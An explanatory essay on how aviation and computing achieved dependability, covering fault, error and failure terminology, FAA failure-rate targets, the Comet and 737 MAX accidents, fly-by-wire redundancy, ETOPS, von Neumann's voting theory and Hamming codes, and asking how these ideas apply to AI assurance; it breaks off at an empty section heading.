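# How aviation and computing became dependable, and whether the same design principles work for AI

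## What separates a working prototype from a dependable system?

Dependability engineering is the discipline of building systems that very rarely fail dangerously, and of justifying that claim before anyone relies on them. Typical examples are aircraft flight controls, railway signals and nuclear shutdown systems. Early aircraft flew and early computers calculated, but both often broke down. Over the twentieth century, engineers in both fields learned to make dangerous failures rare. AI developers now face a similar problem, because a model that does well in a demonstration may still fail too often for people to depend on it.

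A working prototype shows only that the system worked when somebody tried it. A device that fails once in every hundred uses still has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred trials without a failure (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so a clean record of that length can't reliably distinguish it from a device that fails a thousand times less often. A dependable system also has a justified bound on how often it fails, such as one failure in a million uses. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) uses the word assurance for the process of justifying such a bound. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues), the field's standard glossary since 2004, defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted".

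*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim about an AI system is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions (often called the operational design domain) and is supported by evidence gathered under those conditions. Average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, does not meet that standard. If a language model answers 95 per cent of exam questions correctly, for example, nobody can tell from that score how often it would delete the wrong record in a year of work on a company's database.

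### Fault, error and failure

The flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Before two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when there was no need to.

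A fault is a defect or breakdown in a part, here the bad sensor. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault causes, here the false angle in the flight computer. A failure is the system's departure from its required behaviour, here the nose-down command. Which term applies depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The sensor's failure was a fault in MCAS, and the failure of MCAS was a fault in the aircraft.

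The design also contained a fault, because a single sensor could trigger a nose-down command. While the sensor worked, the fault was dormant, Avižienis and colleagues' term for a fault that is present but causes no error. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces the crashes to safety requirements that did not address how likely or how hazardous a single bad sensor was, so better programming from the same requirements would not have helped.

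### Three strategies

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system as being in one of four states: OK, error, safe failure or unsafe failure. A fault takes it from OK to error. If something detects and corrects the error in time, the system returns to OK. Otherwise it fails, either safely or unsafely. Each strategy for dependability acts on a different step in this process.

Fault avoidance aims to prevent the step from OK to error by designing and checking the system so that it contains few or no faults. With fault tolerance, designers expect errors and build the system to return to OK before it fails. Failure management steers the system into a safe failure when fault tolerance is missing or has not worked. For example, a broken-down train stops, and staff take it out of service. After an unsafe failure such as a train crash, only resilience is left, which means recovering and adapting, for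 instance by revising the signalling. Bloomfield and Rushby count resilience as part of failure management.

For MCAS, a better sensor or a stricter review of the requirements would have been fault avoidance. Comparing two sensors would have allowed failure management. If they disagree, one must be wrong, but the software cannot determine which, so it can only switch itself off and leave the flying to the pilots. With three sensors, the software can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two and keep operating, which is fault tolerance. Engineers call this three-sensor arrangement triple redundancy with voting.

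Switching off a function is safe only where the larger system can do without it. A train can quickly reach a safe state by stopping, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so some of its functions have to keep working after a fault, at least until it lands.

Traditional practice for critical systems relies first on fault avoidance, uses fault tolerance mostly for hardware, and treats resilience as a last resort. Fault tolerance suits hardware because even well-designed parts wear out, and spares can replace them. Software faults come from mistakes people made while specifying or writing it rather than from wear, so a second copy contains the same faults.

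### Counting failures

Engineers measure failure differently for functions that run continuously and functions that run only when needed. The natural measure is failures per hour for flight controls and the probability of failure per demand for an emergency shutdown system. Aviation has used more than one unit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall a requirement of less than 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) "per hour, or per cycle" for some aircraft equipment.

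A failure rate per demand doesn't show how often a system will fail unless we also know how many demands it will meet. A shutdown system that fails on one demand in 1,000 and meets one demand a year will fail about once in a thousand years. A chatbot with the same failure rate that receives a million questions a day will fail about a thousand times a day. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure for AI in miles, hours of task time or calls to software tools. They also point out that operators rarely record exposure, so the public has counts of incidents but no rates.

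How the parts of a system combine matters as much as how good each one is. Parts are in series when the system needs all of them. If their failures are independent, the reliability of the whole is the product of the reliabilities of the parts:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

As with the hundred trials above, a system that needs all of its hundred parts to work will work 37 per cent of the time if each part works 99 per cent of the time. Raising each part to 99.9 per cent raises the system to about 90 per cent, which is still far too low for an aircraft.

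Parts are in parallel when any one of them is enough. The system then fails only if all of them fail, so the failure probabilities multiply instead:

F = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

If one hydraulic pump fails on one flight in a thousand, two pumps both fail on one flight in a million, and three all fail on one in a billion. Redundancy is attractive because no single pump is nearly that reliable.

The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Contaminated fluid, a local fire, a loss of electrical power or a mistake in the pumps' shared requirements could stop all three pumps at once. Engineers call this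 a common-cause failure, and it can make three pumps little more reliable than one. The calculation also leaves out accidents in which every part meets its specification but the way the parts interact causes harm.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The more severe a failure condition is, the less often the FAA allows it to occur. A "major" condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur at most on the order of 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" condition, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people. A "catastrophic" condition, which involves multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", by which the FAA means that it is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type.

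That rule leads to a number in a few steps, as Bloomfield and Rushby show. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights, and an average flight lasts about 90 minutes. At the upper end this comes to 1.5 × 10⁹ flight hours. For the expected number of catastrophic events to stay below one, the rate must satisfy

rate × 1.5 × 10⁹ hours < 1, so rate < 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour,

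or roughly one in a billion flight hours. At the lower end, with 10⁸ flights, the same sum gives about 7 × 10⁻⁹. The target is an order of magnitude and nobody treats it as more exact than that. No test programme could run long enough to measure such a rate directly.

The FAA traces the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, so they allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982.

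So the target applies to one failure condition at a time and is not a forecast for the whole aircraft. A hundred conditions, each exactly at the limit, would produce about 150 catastrophes over 1.5 billion flight hours. The FAA says its numbers are not goals or expectations for accident rates, and it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The figure has rough origins, but the FAA defends it on the practical ground that aircraft have been acceptably safe under the combined rules.

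### The fail-safe principles

An older and simpler rule underlies the numbers. Designers must assume that any single part or connection will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and must ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. The current edition of the FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309 lists eleven design principles for meeting this rule. The table gives the FAA's names for them, slightly shortened, with an everyday example of each.

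| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Designed integrity and quality, including life limits | Mechanics replace a turbine disc after a set number of flights, even if it looks sound. |
| Redundancy or backup systems | A second engine keeps the aircraft flying when the other stops. |
| Isolation or segregation | Two sets of control wiring run along opposite sides of the fuselage, so that one fire cannot cut both. |
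| Proven reliability | A type of pump has a long service record, so two are unlikely to fail on the same flight. |
| Failure annunciation or indication | A cockpit light comes on when hydraulic pressure drops. |
| Flightcrew procedures | Pilots follow a checklist for an engine fire. |
| Checkability | A computer tests itself each time it powers up. |
| Designed failure effect limits | A single fault in the brakes can at most double the braking distance. |
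| Designed failure path | An engine mount breaks at a chosen point, so that an engine torn loose does not rip open the fuel tank. |
| Margins or factors of safety | The wing can carry one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. |
| Error tolerance | Neighbouring cables have plugs of different shapes, so that a mechanic cannot swap them. |

In the last row, "error" means a mistake by a person, as the FAA uses the word, rather than a wrong internal state, as defined above.

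The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the previous edition, lists the same eleven principles in the same order, with small differences in wording, such as a note that isolation "is also termed independence". Both editions warn that one principle alone is seldom adequate and that a fail-safe design usually needs two or more. For example, a backup pump does little good if a leak in the main pump also drains the backup, or if the backup failed a month ago and nobody noticed.

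In 1988 the FAA wrote that its methods did not, in general, apply directly to software, because nobody could feasibly assess the number or kinds of mistakes that remained in a program after testing. For complex systems, the FAA now uses development assurance, a process in which engineers check that the requirements are correct and complete, and then that the design meets them. The more severe the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous the process has to be. The process works only if engineers wrote the design down and can examine it.

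### What a learned system is

A learned system's behaviour comes mainly from its parameters, which are numbers that a training program fits to data. A large language model has billions of them. Engineers choose the general form of the calculation, collect examples and write a formula that scores how far the system's output is from the desired one. The training program runs the system on some examples, works out which small change to each parameter would improve the score, makes the changes and repeats this a very large number of times. Developers first train a language model this way to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. People use this method because for many tasks nobody knows how to write the rules. A programmer can state exactly when an aircraft is too low, but nobody has managed to state in code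 what every pedestrian looks like from every angle and in any light, or what makes a summary faithful. Training produces a system that often handles such cases well, but its parameters contain no list of rules for an engineer to review.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that fault avoidance cannot at present be the main strategy for such systems, because it requires a thorough understanding of how a component works, and the inner workings of a learned component are opaque. Proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" would prove properties of an AI system's behaviour mathematically, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider them speculative. They would rely mostly on fault tolerance, with simpler components that check the learned one while it runs, and on resilience where society can accept some failures. Fault tolerance needs requirements precise enough for a checker to recognise an error. Engineers can write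 such a requirement for an aircraft's altitude in one line, but it is much harder to write one for the advice a chatbot gives to a patient.

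## How did aviation make aircraft dependable?

In 1959, at the start of the jet age, airlines had more than 35 fatal accidents per million jet departures. By 1969 the rate was below five, according to Boeing figures that Werfelman cites in *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (2025). ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted four fatal accidents in about 38 million flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million. The comparison is rough because jets made few flights in 1959 and because Boeing and ICAO count different sets of aircraft, but neither problem comes close to explaining a three-hundredfold fall.

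Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra at MIT calculated the worldwide risk that a passenger dies after boarding a flight, counting deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News, in *Study: Flying Keeps Getting Safer*, gives their results:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
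| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

A single year's figures are a poor guide to safety. ICAO's fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because the crash of Air India Flight 171 alone killed 260 people. Accident counts also depend on definitions. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, twice ICAO's number. Its five-year average improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) leaves out the Air India crash because its cause was still undetermined, and puts the fatal accident rate for 2016–25 at 60 per cent lower than in the previous decade.

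Better aircraft account for some of this, though it is hard to say how much. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations, with fatal accident rates of 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 per million flights. The figure for the earliest jets dates from about 1981, when air traffic control and training were also less developed. The rates for the two newest generations both cover the ten years to 2025, so comparing them is fairer, but Airbus has an interest in the result because its aircraft make 79 per cent of the newest generation's flights. How airlines and governments run aviation clearly also matters. Barnett and Reig Torra found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the countries with the weakest safety records as in those with the strongest, and airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft types.

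### Reliable parts, then spare parts

Early builders tried to make aircraft safe by making each part durable, as McCormick, Graydon and colleagues recount in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*. Engines still stopped in flight. In the 1920s and 1930s, some designers accepted this and gave airliners such as the Ford Trimotor and the Junkers 52 three engines, so that pilots had a decent chance of surviving if one failed.

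Extra engines help only if the aircraft can fly with one stopped. Suppose each engine stops on one flight in a hundred. An aircraft that needs all three of its engines will lack enough power on about three flights in a hundred, which is worse than having a single engine. If any two are enough, it will lack power only when at least two stop on the same flight, which happens on about three flights in ten thousand.

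As with the hydraulic pumps in the previous section, this calculation is valid only if the engines fail independently. McCormick and colleagues describe an airliner with four generator control units, any one of which could have failed without much harm. All four were close together in the belly, under a galley sink, and were ruined when the sink overflowed. Designers now look for such common causes and keep redundant parts away from each other and from shared hazards.

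Passengers also could not tell a sound design from a poor one. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the US federal government in charge of approving aircraft. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*, the aviation industry itself had pressed for the law, because its leaders believed that flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. The government issued its first type certificate, which approves a design rather than a single aircraft, on 29 March 1927 for the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane (*The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*). By January 1930 the FAA's predecessor had issued 287 certificates.

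### The Comet and the misleading test

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. To fly economically, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to hold in more pressure. Each flight stretched the cabin's metal skin and then relaxed it. Enough of these cycles can cause fatigue, in which metal develops cracks and breaks under a load it has carried many times before.

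De Havilland knew it was going beyond existing experience and tested more severely than the rules demanded. Regulators required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage, and de Havilland tested to double. Its engineers believed a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the official inquiry, notes that the British airworthiness authority and other experts shared this belief. In 1953 de Havilland also pressurised a test cabin repeatedly to measure its fatigue life. The cabin lasted 16,000 cycles before cracking at a window corner. The result looked reassuring because the company planned for a life of 10,000 flights.

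On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded the fleet while de Havilland modified everything it thought might have caused the crash, but nobody suspected fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples after only 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people.

Investigators then put a complete Comet fuselage, taken from an aircraft that had made 1,230 pressurised flights, into a tank of water. They filled the cabin with water too, then repeatedly pumped in more to match the pressure of a flight and released it. A cabin full of compressed air would burst when it failed and destroy the evidence, but water barely compresses, so the cabin would only split. After 1,830 cycles in the tank, or about 3,060 including its earlier flights, the cabin split at the corner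 of an escape-hatch window. Searchers used the finding to work out where the first pieces of the Elba aircraft should have fallen, and within hours they recovered a section of roof with fatigue damage at a window.

The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains why the earlier test had been so inaccurate. The squarish windows concentrated stress at their corners, raising it well above the level de Havilland had calculated. When the company tested its cabin to double pressure, the metal at those corners changed permanently and became more resistant to fatigue. De Havilland then used the same cabin for the fatigue test. No passenger-carrying Comet had gone through the double-pressure test, so none had the strengthened corners. In 1956 British regulators began to require a fatigue test on a cabin not previously used for strength tests.

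Investigators thought the Naples aircraft had probably failed in the same way as the Elba one, but they could not confirm it. If it did, three cabins of the same design failed after about 900, 1,290 and 3,060 pressurised flights, so even a fair test of one cabin would have been a poor guide to when the first in the fleet would fail.

### Living with cracks

The Comet's designers had followed an approach called safe life, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and replace or repair it before then. This approach depends on an accurate estimate. Boeing and other manufacturers applied fail-safe design to the structure of their jets, so that it could survive a broken part. If one part cracked through, its neighbours would carry the load, and strips of extra metal in the skin would stop a crack or divert it.

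This approach works only if somebody finds the broken part before its neighbours break too. In May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter lost half of its tailplane on the approach to Lusaka, and all six people aboard died. The tailplane had a back-up load path, but a fatigue crack had broken the main one without anybody noticing. The remaining structure couldn't carry the load long enough for an inspection to find the damage.

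In 1978 the FAA changed its rules to require damage tolerance for most of the structure of new airliners. Engineers now assume that cracks exist, calculate how fast they will grow, and set inspections so that mechanics find them in time. The usual starting point is a relation that the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues developed in the early 1960s:

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ, with ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

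Here a is the crack length, N is the number of flights, and da/dN is the crack growth per flight. Δσ is how much the stress rises and falls on each flight, and Y depends on the shape of the part. Engineers measure C and m for each metal in the laboratory. For aluminium alloys m is often around 3, so doubling Δσ makes a crack of a given length grow about eight times as fast. Growth also speeds up as the crack lengthens, because a appears on the right-hand side of the equation.

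To schedule inspections, engineers calculate how many flights it takes a crack to grow from the shortest length mechanics can reliably find to the length at which the structure could no longer carry its required load. If the answer is 12,000 flights, an airline might inspect every 4,000, which gives it three chances to find the crack. If each inspection misses one such crack in ten, all three miss one in a thousand. In practice they miss somewhat more, since a crack that is hard to see the first time is usually hard to see again.

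Calculating how one crack grows may still not predict the effect of many cracks together. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that had made almost 90,000 flights lost a large section of its cabin roof, and a flight attendant died. Small cracks had formed at many rivet holes and joined up. The FAA later required manufacturers to show by full-scale fatigue testing that such widespread cracking would not occur within the aircraft's design life. Manufacturers also had to limit how long the inspection programme remains valid.

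### When nothing is broken

Stronger structures could not prevent accidents in which a sound aircraft flew into a mountain because its crew had lost track of its position. Manufacturers responded with electronic map displays and with equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. According to Airbus, the rate of these accidents was 87 per cent lower for the generation of jets that introduced the displays than for the one before. From the late 1970s, airlines also began to train junior pilots to challenge a captain's mistakes, and captains to listen, which made junior pilots a more useful check on captains. Clearfield and Tilcsik, writing for LSE Business Review, credit this training with changing the culture of the whole industry.

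Pilots could also lose control of a fully working aircraft, for example by flying it so slowly or steeply that the wings stopped producing enough lift (a stall). A warning might not be enough to prevent this. A computer placed between the pilot and the control surfaces could prevent more of these accidents by blocking dangerous commands, but it had to be extremely dependable.

### How flight controls became electronic

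In older airliners, the pilot's controls move cables, which operate hydraulic valves or the control surfaces themselves. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how to move the surfaces. Automatic landing systems were an early test of computers in a critical role. The first wide-body jets of the 1970s could land in zero visibility under automatic control, and the systems had to be designed so that no single fault would cause a crash. But they had to work only for the few minutes of approach and landing, while fly-by-wire computers have to work for the entire flight.

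NASA wanted to go further because computers could stabilise aircraft shapes that burn less fuel but that a human pilot could not hold steady. The FAA first proposed that the computers should be as reliable as the wings, since such an aircraft could not fly safely without either. But designers could not use "never fail" to decide how many computers to install or when their work was finished. After further talks, the FAA sent NASA a one-page memo in May 1974. The FAA wrote that it had accepted analyses predicting a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, and that the loss of all channels of a fly-by-wire system on the same flight should be extremely improbable. Engineers could work towards this target by measuring how often individual computers failed, inserting faults to see how well the system recovered, and calculating how often all the channels would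 fail together.

### The Airbus A320

The A320 entered service in 1988 as the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. It has seven flight-control computers: two for the elevators and ailerons (which pitch and roll the aircraft), three for the spoilers and elevators, and two mainly for the rudder.

The five elevator, aileron and spoiler computers check themselves. Each consists of two halves with separate processors and separate programs. One half calculates the command for a control surface, and the other does its own calculation and compares the results. If they differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects and another takes over. Nobody needs to work out which half was wrong, because both disconnect together. Four of the five computers can control the elevators, each taking over if the previous one disconnects.

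Airbus also made the computers different from each other, an approach called design diversity. The elevator and aileron computers use Motorola processors, the spoiler and elevator computers use Intel ones, and different companies built the two kinds. The two halves of each computer run separate programs, making four programs across the two kinds, so a coding mistake in one should not appear in the others. But all four programs start from common requirements for how the aircraft should fly, and a mistake in those requirements could affect all of them.

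When everything works, the computers stop the pilots from stalling the aircraft, overloading its structure or banking it beyond 67 degrees. After certain combinations of faults, the system drops some of these protections, and after worse ones the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick directly. If all the computers stop, the pilots can steer with mechanical links to the rudder and the tailplane while they try to restart the computers.

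Each step down leaves more to the pilots when something has already gone wrong. In 2009 ice crystals blocked all three airspeed probes on an Air France A330, a larger Airbus with similar controls. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its stall protection. One pilot then pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. Clearfield and Tilcsik point out that the two control columns of a Boeing 737 move together, so each pilot can see and feel what the other is doing. Airbus sidesticks move independently, which makes a colleague's mistake harder to notice.

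Even so, the record of these controls is good. Airbus finds that loss-of-control accidents are 91 per cent rarer in fly-by-wire jets than in the previous generation. Some of that difference is probably because fly-by-wire jets are newer and are flown by airlines that can afford newer aircraft.

### The Boeing 777

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995 with a different arrangement. It has three main flight computers, each containing one processor each from Intel, Motorola and AMD. Inside each computer, one processor issues commands while the other two check it. If the commanding processor fails, another can take its place.

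The three computers exchange their proposed commands over three separate data links, and the system uses the middle value. If they propose moving a surface by 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees, the surface moves by 2.1. A single wild value can never be the middle one, so the aircraft keeps flying normally even if the faulty computer hasn't been identified. Each computer receives on all three links but can transmit on only one, so a faulty computer can't jam them all.

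All nine processors run software that Boeing's supplier compiled from the same source code, using three different compilers (programs that translate code into instructions for a processor). Boeing considered having separate teams write separate versions but decided against it. The 777 is therefore well protected against a flaw in one make of processor or one compiler, but it relies on fault avoidance to protect against mistakes in the source code.

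If the 777's main computers fail, four simpler electronic units can pass the pilots' commands straight to the surfaces. If those also fail, cables still connect the cockpit to the tailplane and one pair of spoilers. Boeing also gave pilots more authority than Airbus did. As a 777 approaches a limit, its controls become harder to move, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

### Two engines over the ocean

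Regulators let twin-engine airliners fly farther from airports as evidence about their engines accumulated. From 1953, American regulators kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their single-engine speed. Piston engines failed often enough to make a longer flight on the remaining engine seriously risky. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began to allow suitable twin-jets to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, under rules known as ETOPS, for extended operations. It extended the limit to 180 minutes in 1988.

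A longer limit required a better record. For 120 minutes, the FAA looked for no more than about 0.05 engine shutdowns per thousand engine hours across the world fleet, and for 180 minutes no more than about 0.02. A simple calculation shows why the shutdown rate matters so much. If each engine shuts down r times per hour, one or other of the two does so 2r times per hour. The chance that the remaining engine also stops during a diversion of T hours is about rT. The rate of losing both is therefore roughly

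2r × rT = 2r²T per flight hour.

With 0.05 shutdowns per thousand hours and a two-hour diversion, the risk is 1 × 10⁻⁸. With 0.02 shutdowns per thousand hours and a three-hour diversion, it is 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. The risk is about four times lower even though the diversion is 50% longer, because the risk depends on the square of the shutdown rate.

Single engine shutdowns, unlike double ones, happen often enough in service to count. The FAA normally wanted about 250,000 engine hours of experience with a type, which would include about five shutdowns at a rate of 0.02 per thousand hours. Estimating the rate of double shutdowns from the rate of single ones assumes that the engines fail independently, so the rules also address causes that could shut down both. For example, an airline should not have the same mechanic do the same job on both engines before a flight, because the mechanic could make the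 same mistake twice.

Airlines also had to earn approval, normally through a year of experience at 120 minutes before moving to 180. Aircraft usually needed service experience first, but the FAA approved the 777 for 180 minutes from its entry into service, based on extra design work and testing that included a thousand flight cycles simulating airline use. Later approvals allowed much longer times, and in 2014 European regulators cleared the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes.

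### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer could apply all of these principles but judges that a function does not need them. The aircraft is a 2010s update of a 1960s design, and Airbus groups it with the generation before fly-by-wire. Its larger engines sat further forward than the old ones and tended to push the nose up when the wing was already at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added MCAS, described in the previous section, to counteract this by moving the tailplane.

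In its first form, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It required both a steep angle and a high acceleration, and it could move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, Boeing found that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed. Engineers removed the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees each time MCAS acted. A false reading from one angle sensor could now trigger a much larger tailplane movement. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

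Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category of event that the FAA allows up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, flies that many hours in little more than a month. If Boeing had rated the event "catastrophic", the FAA's rules would have forbidden a design in which a single fault could cause it, but with the lower rating, the rules allowed the design to rely on a single sensor.

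The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, correct the nose with their normal controls and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moves the tailplane. Its engineers tested this in a simulator but did not reproduce the other effects of a faulty angle sensor. On the accident flights, the same fault also triggered airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it, and it did so more than twenty times on the first accident flight. Pilots were in effect the only back-up for the sensor, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual, and before the first crash they did not know it existed.

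The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. Before the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and switch off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once for each steep-angle event, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can correct by pulling on the column. Boeing's accident summary lists no other 737 MAX hull loss through 2025.

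## How did computing build reliable machines from unreliable parts?

The Boeing 777's flight computers vote on each command so that one faulty computer cannot misdirect the aircraft. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory of such voting a few months before the Comet entered service. Early electronic computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could give a wrong signal, and a long calculation used each of them millions of times. Von Neumann treated errors as a normal part of a machine's operation in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures he published in 1956. He asked how accurate a machine could be if every part, including the parts that corrected the others, sometimes gave a wrong output.

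### Three copies and a vote

The simplest method is to run three copies of a machine on the same input and accept the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose the answer is yes or no, each copy is wrong with probability p, and the copies' mistakes are independent. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the one that is right. All three are wrong with probability p³. The chance of a wrong majority is therefore

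3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.01, the majority is wrong with probability about 0.0003, so voting makes wrong answers more than thirty times rarer. With p = 0.1, it makes them less than four times rarer, and at p = 0.5 it makes no difference. Above 0.5, voting makes wrong answers more common. For example, copies that are each wrong 60 per cent of the time produce a wrong majority about 65 per cent of the time. Voting also can't correct a design mistake that all three copies share.

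The formula assumes a perfect voter. If the voter itself gives the wrong output with probability ε, von Neumann showed that the chance of a wrong result becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

If the voter and the copies each have an error rate of 0.01, the whole system's error rate is 0.0103, slightly worse than one copy with no voter. If the voter errs only once in 10,000 operations, the system's error rate falls to 0.0004. So a single voter has to be much more reliable than the machines it compares, which usually means it has to be much simpler.

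The alternative is to replicate the voter too. Three voters each compare the outputs of the three copies, and each passes its result to a different copy of the next stage. A faulty voter then corrupts the input of only one copy, and the next round of voting corrects the error. But if the machine has a single output, some last part has to produce it, and the machine can't be more reliable than that part.

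### Von Neumann's threshold

Repeated voting keeps errors under control only if each voter errs less than one time in six. The machine's error rate then settles slightly above the voter's own. Voters that err 8 per cent of the time, for example, can hold it at about 10 per cent. If voters err one time in six or more, errors accumulate from stage to stage until the output is no better than a coin toss.

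The limit of one in six applies to the most favourable case, where the three inputs to every voter should be identical. A useful circuit also has to combine signals that differ, which adds errors. Von Neumann's proof for arbitrary circuits required parts that err less than 0.73 per cent of the time. Its construction also tripled the circuit for each step in the calculation, so a 160-step calculation would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

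He found a method that needed fewer parts, which he called multiplexing. Each wire becomes a bundle of N wires carrying the same signal. If at least 93 per cent of the wires are on, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7 per cent are on, it means no. Anything in between is a malfunction. After each step of the calculation, a restoring stage reduces the number of wrong wires. One way to do this is to shuffle the wires, take them in threes and output the majority of each three. If 10 per cent of the incoming wires are wrong, the formula above gives 2.8 per cent of the outgoing wires wrong, plus any new mistakes the restoring stage makes. Without the shuffling, wires that went wrong together would stay together and outnumber a correct one.

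The threshold for this scheme was an error rate of about 1.07 per cent. Below that rate, designers can make a malfunction as rare as they like by adding wires, but above it no number of wires is enough. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 tubes, each operating every five microseconds and erring once in 200 operations, or 0.5 per cent of the time. To run for eight hours between errors, it would still need bundles of about 14,000 wires. Making the bundles 25 per cent larger would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable, but he judged the technique impractical with the components of his day.

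### Error-correcting codes

Stored data needs much less duplication. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a code in 1950 that can protect four bits (zeros or ones) by adding three more, while keeping three full copies would add eight.

The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of the seven-bit code, and the check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4. The computer sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of ones.

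| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

To store 1011, the computer puts those bits in the four data positions. The check bits must then be 0, 1 and 0, so the complete word is 0110011. Suppose the sixth bit flips, and the word becomes 0110001. When the computer reads the word, the group of check bit 1 still has an even number of ones, but the groups of check bits 2 and 4 have odd numbers. The computer adds the numbers of the failed checks, 2 + 4, to get 6, the position of the flipped bit, and flips that bit back. This works because each position belongs to a different combination of groups.

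Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits, and seven are enough for 64 bits of data. But if two bits in a word flip, the sum points to the wrong place and the "repair" adds a third error. Server memory usually has one more check bit, which reveals that two bits have flipped, though not which two. Stored information decays, as Gács (1986) put it in later work on von Neumann's problem, so a computer must actively maintain it. In practice, that means finding and fixing single flips before a second one occurs in the same word.

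Error-correcting codes reduce radiation-caused errors about a thousandfold in one common type of on-chip memory, according to research cited in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021). But a code that protects stored data can't detect when a processor has added two numbers incorrectly, because the check bits are computed from the wrong sum and therefore match it.

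### When a faulty part sends conflicting messages

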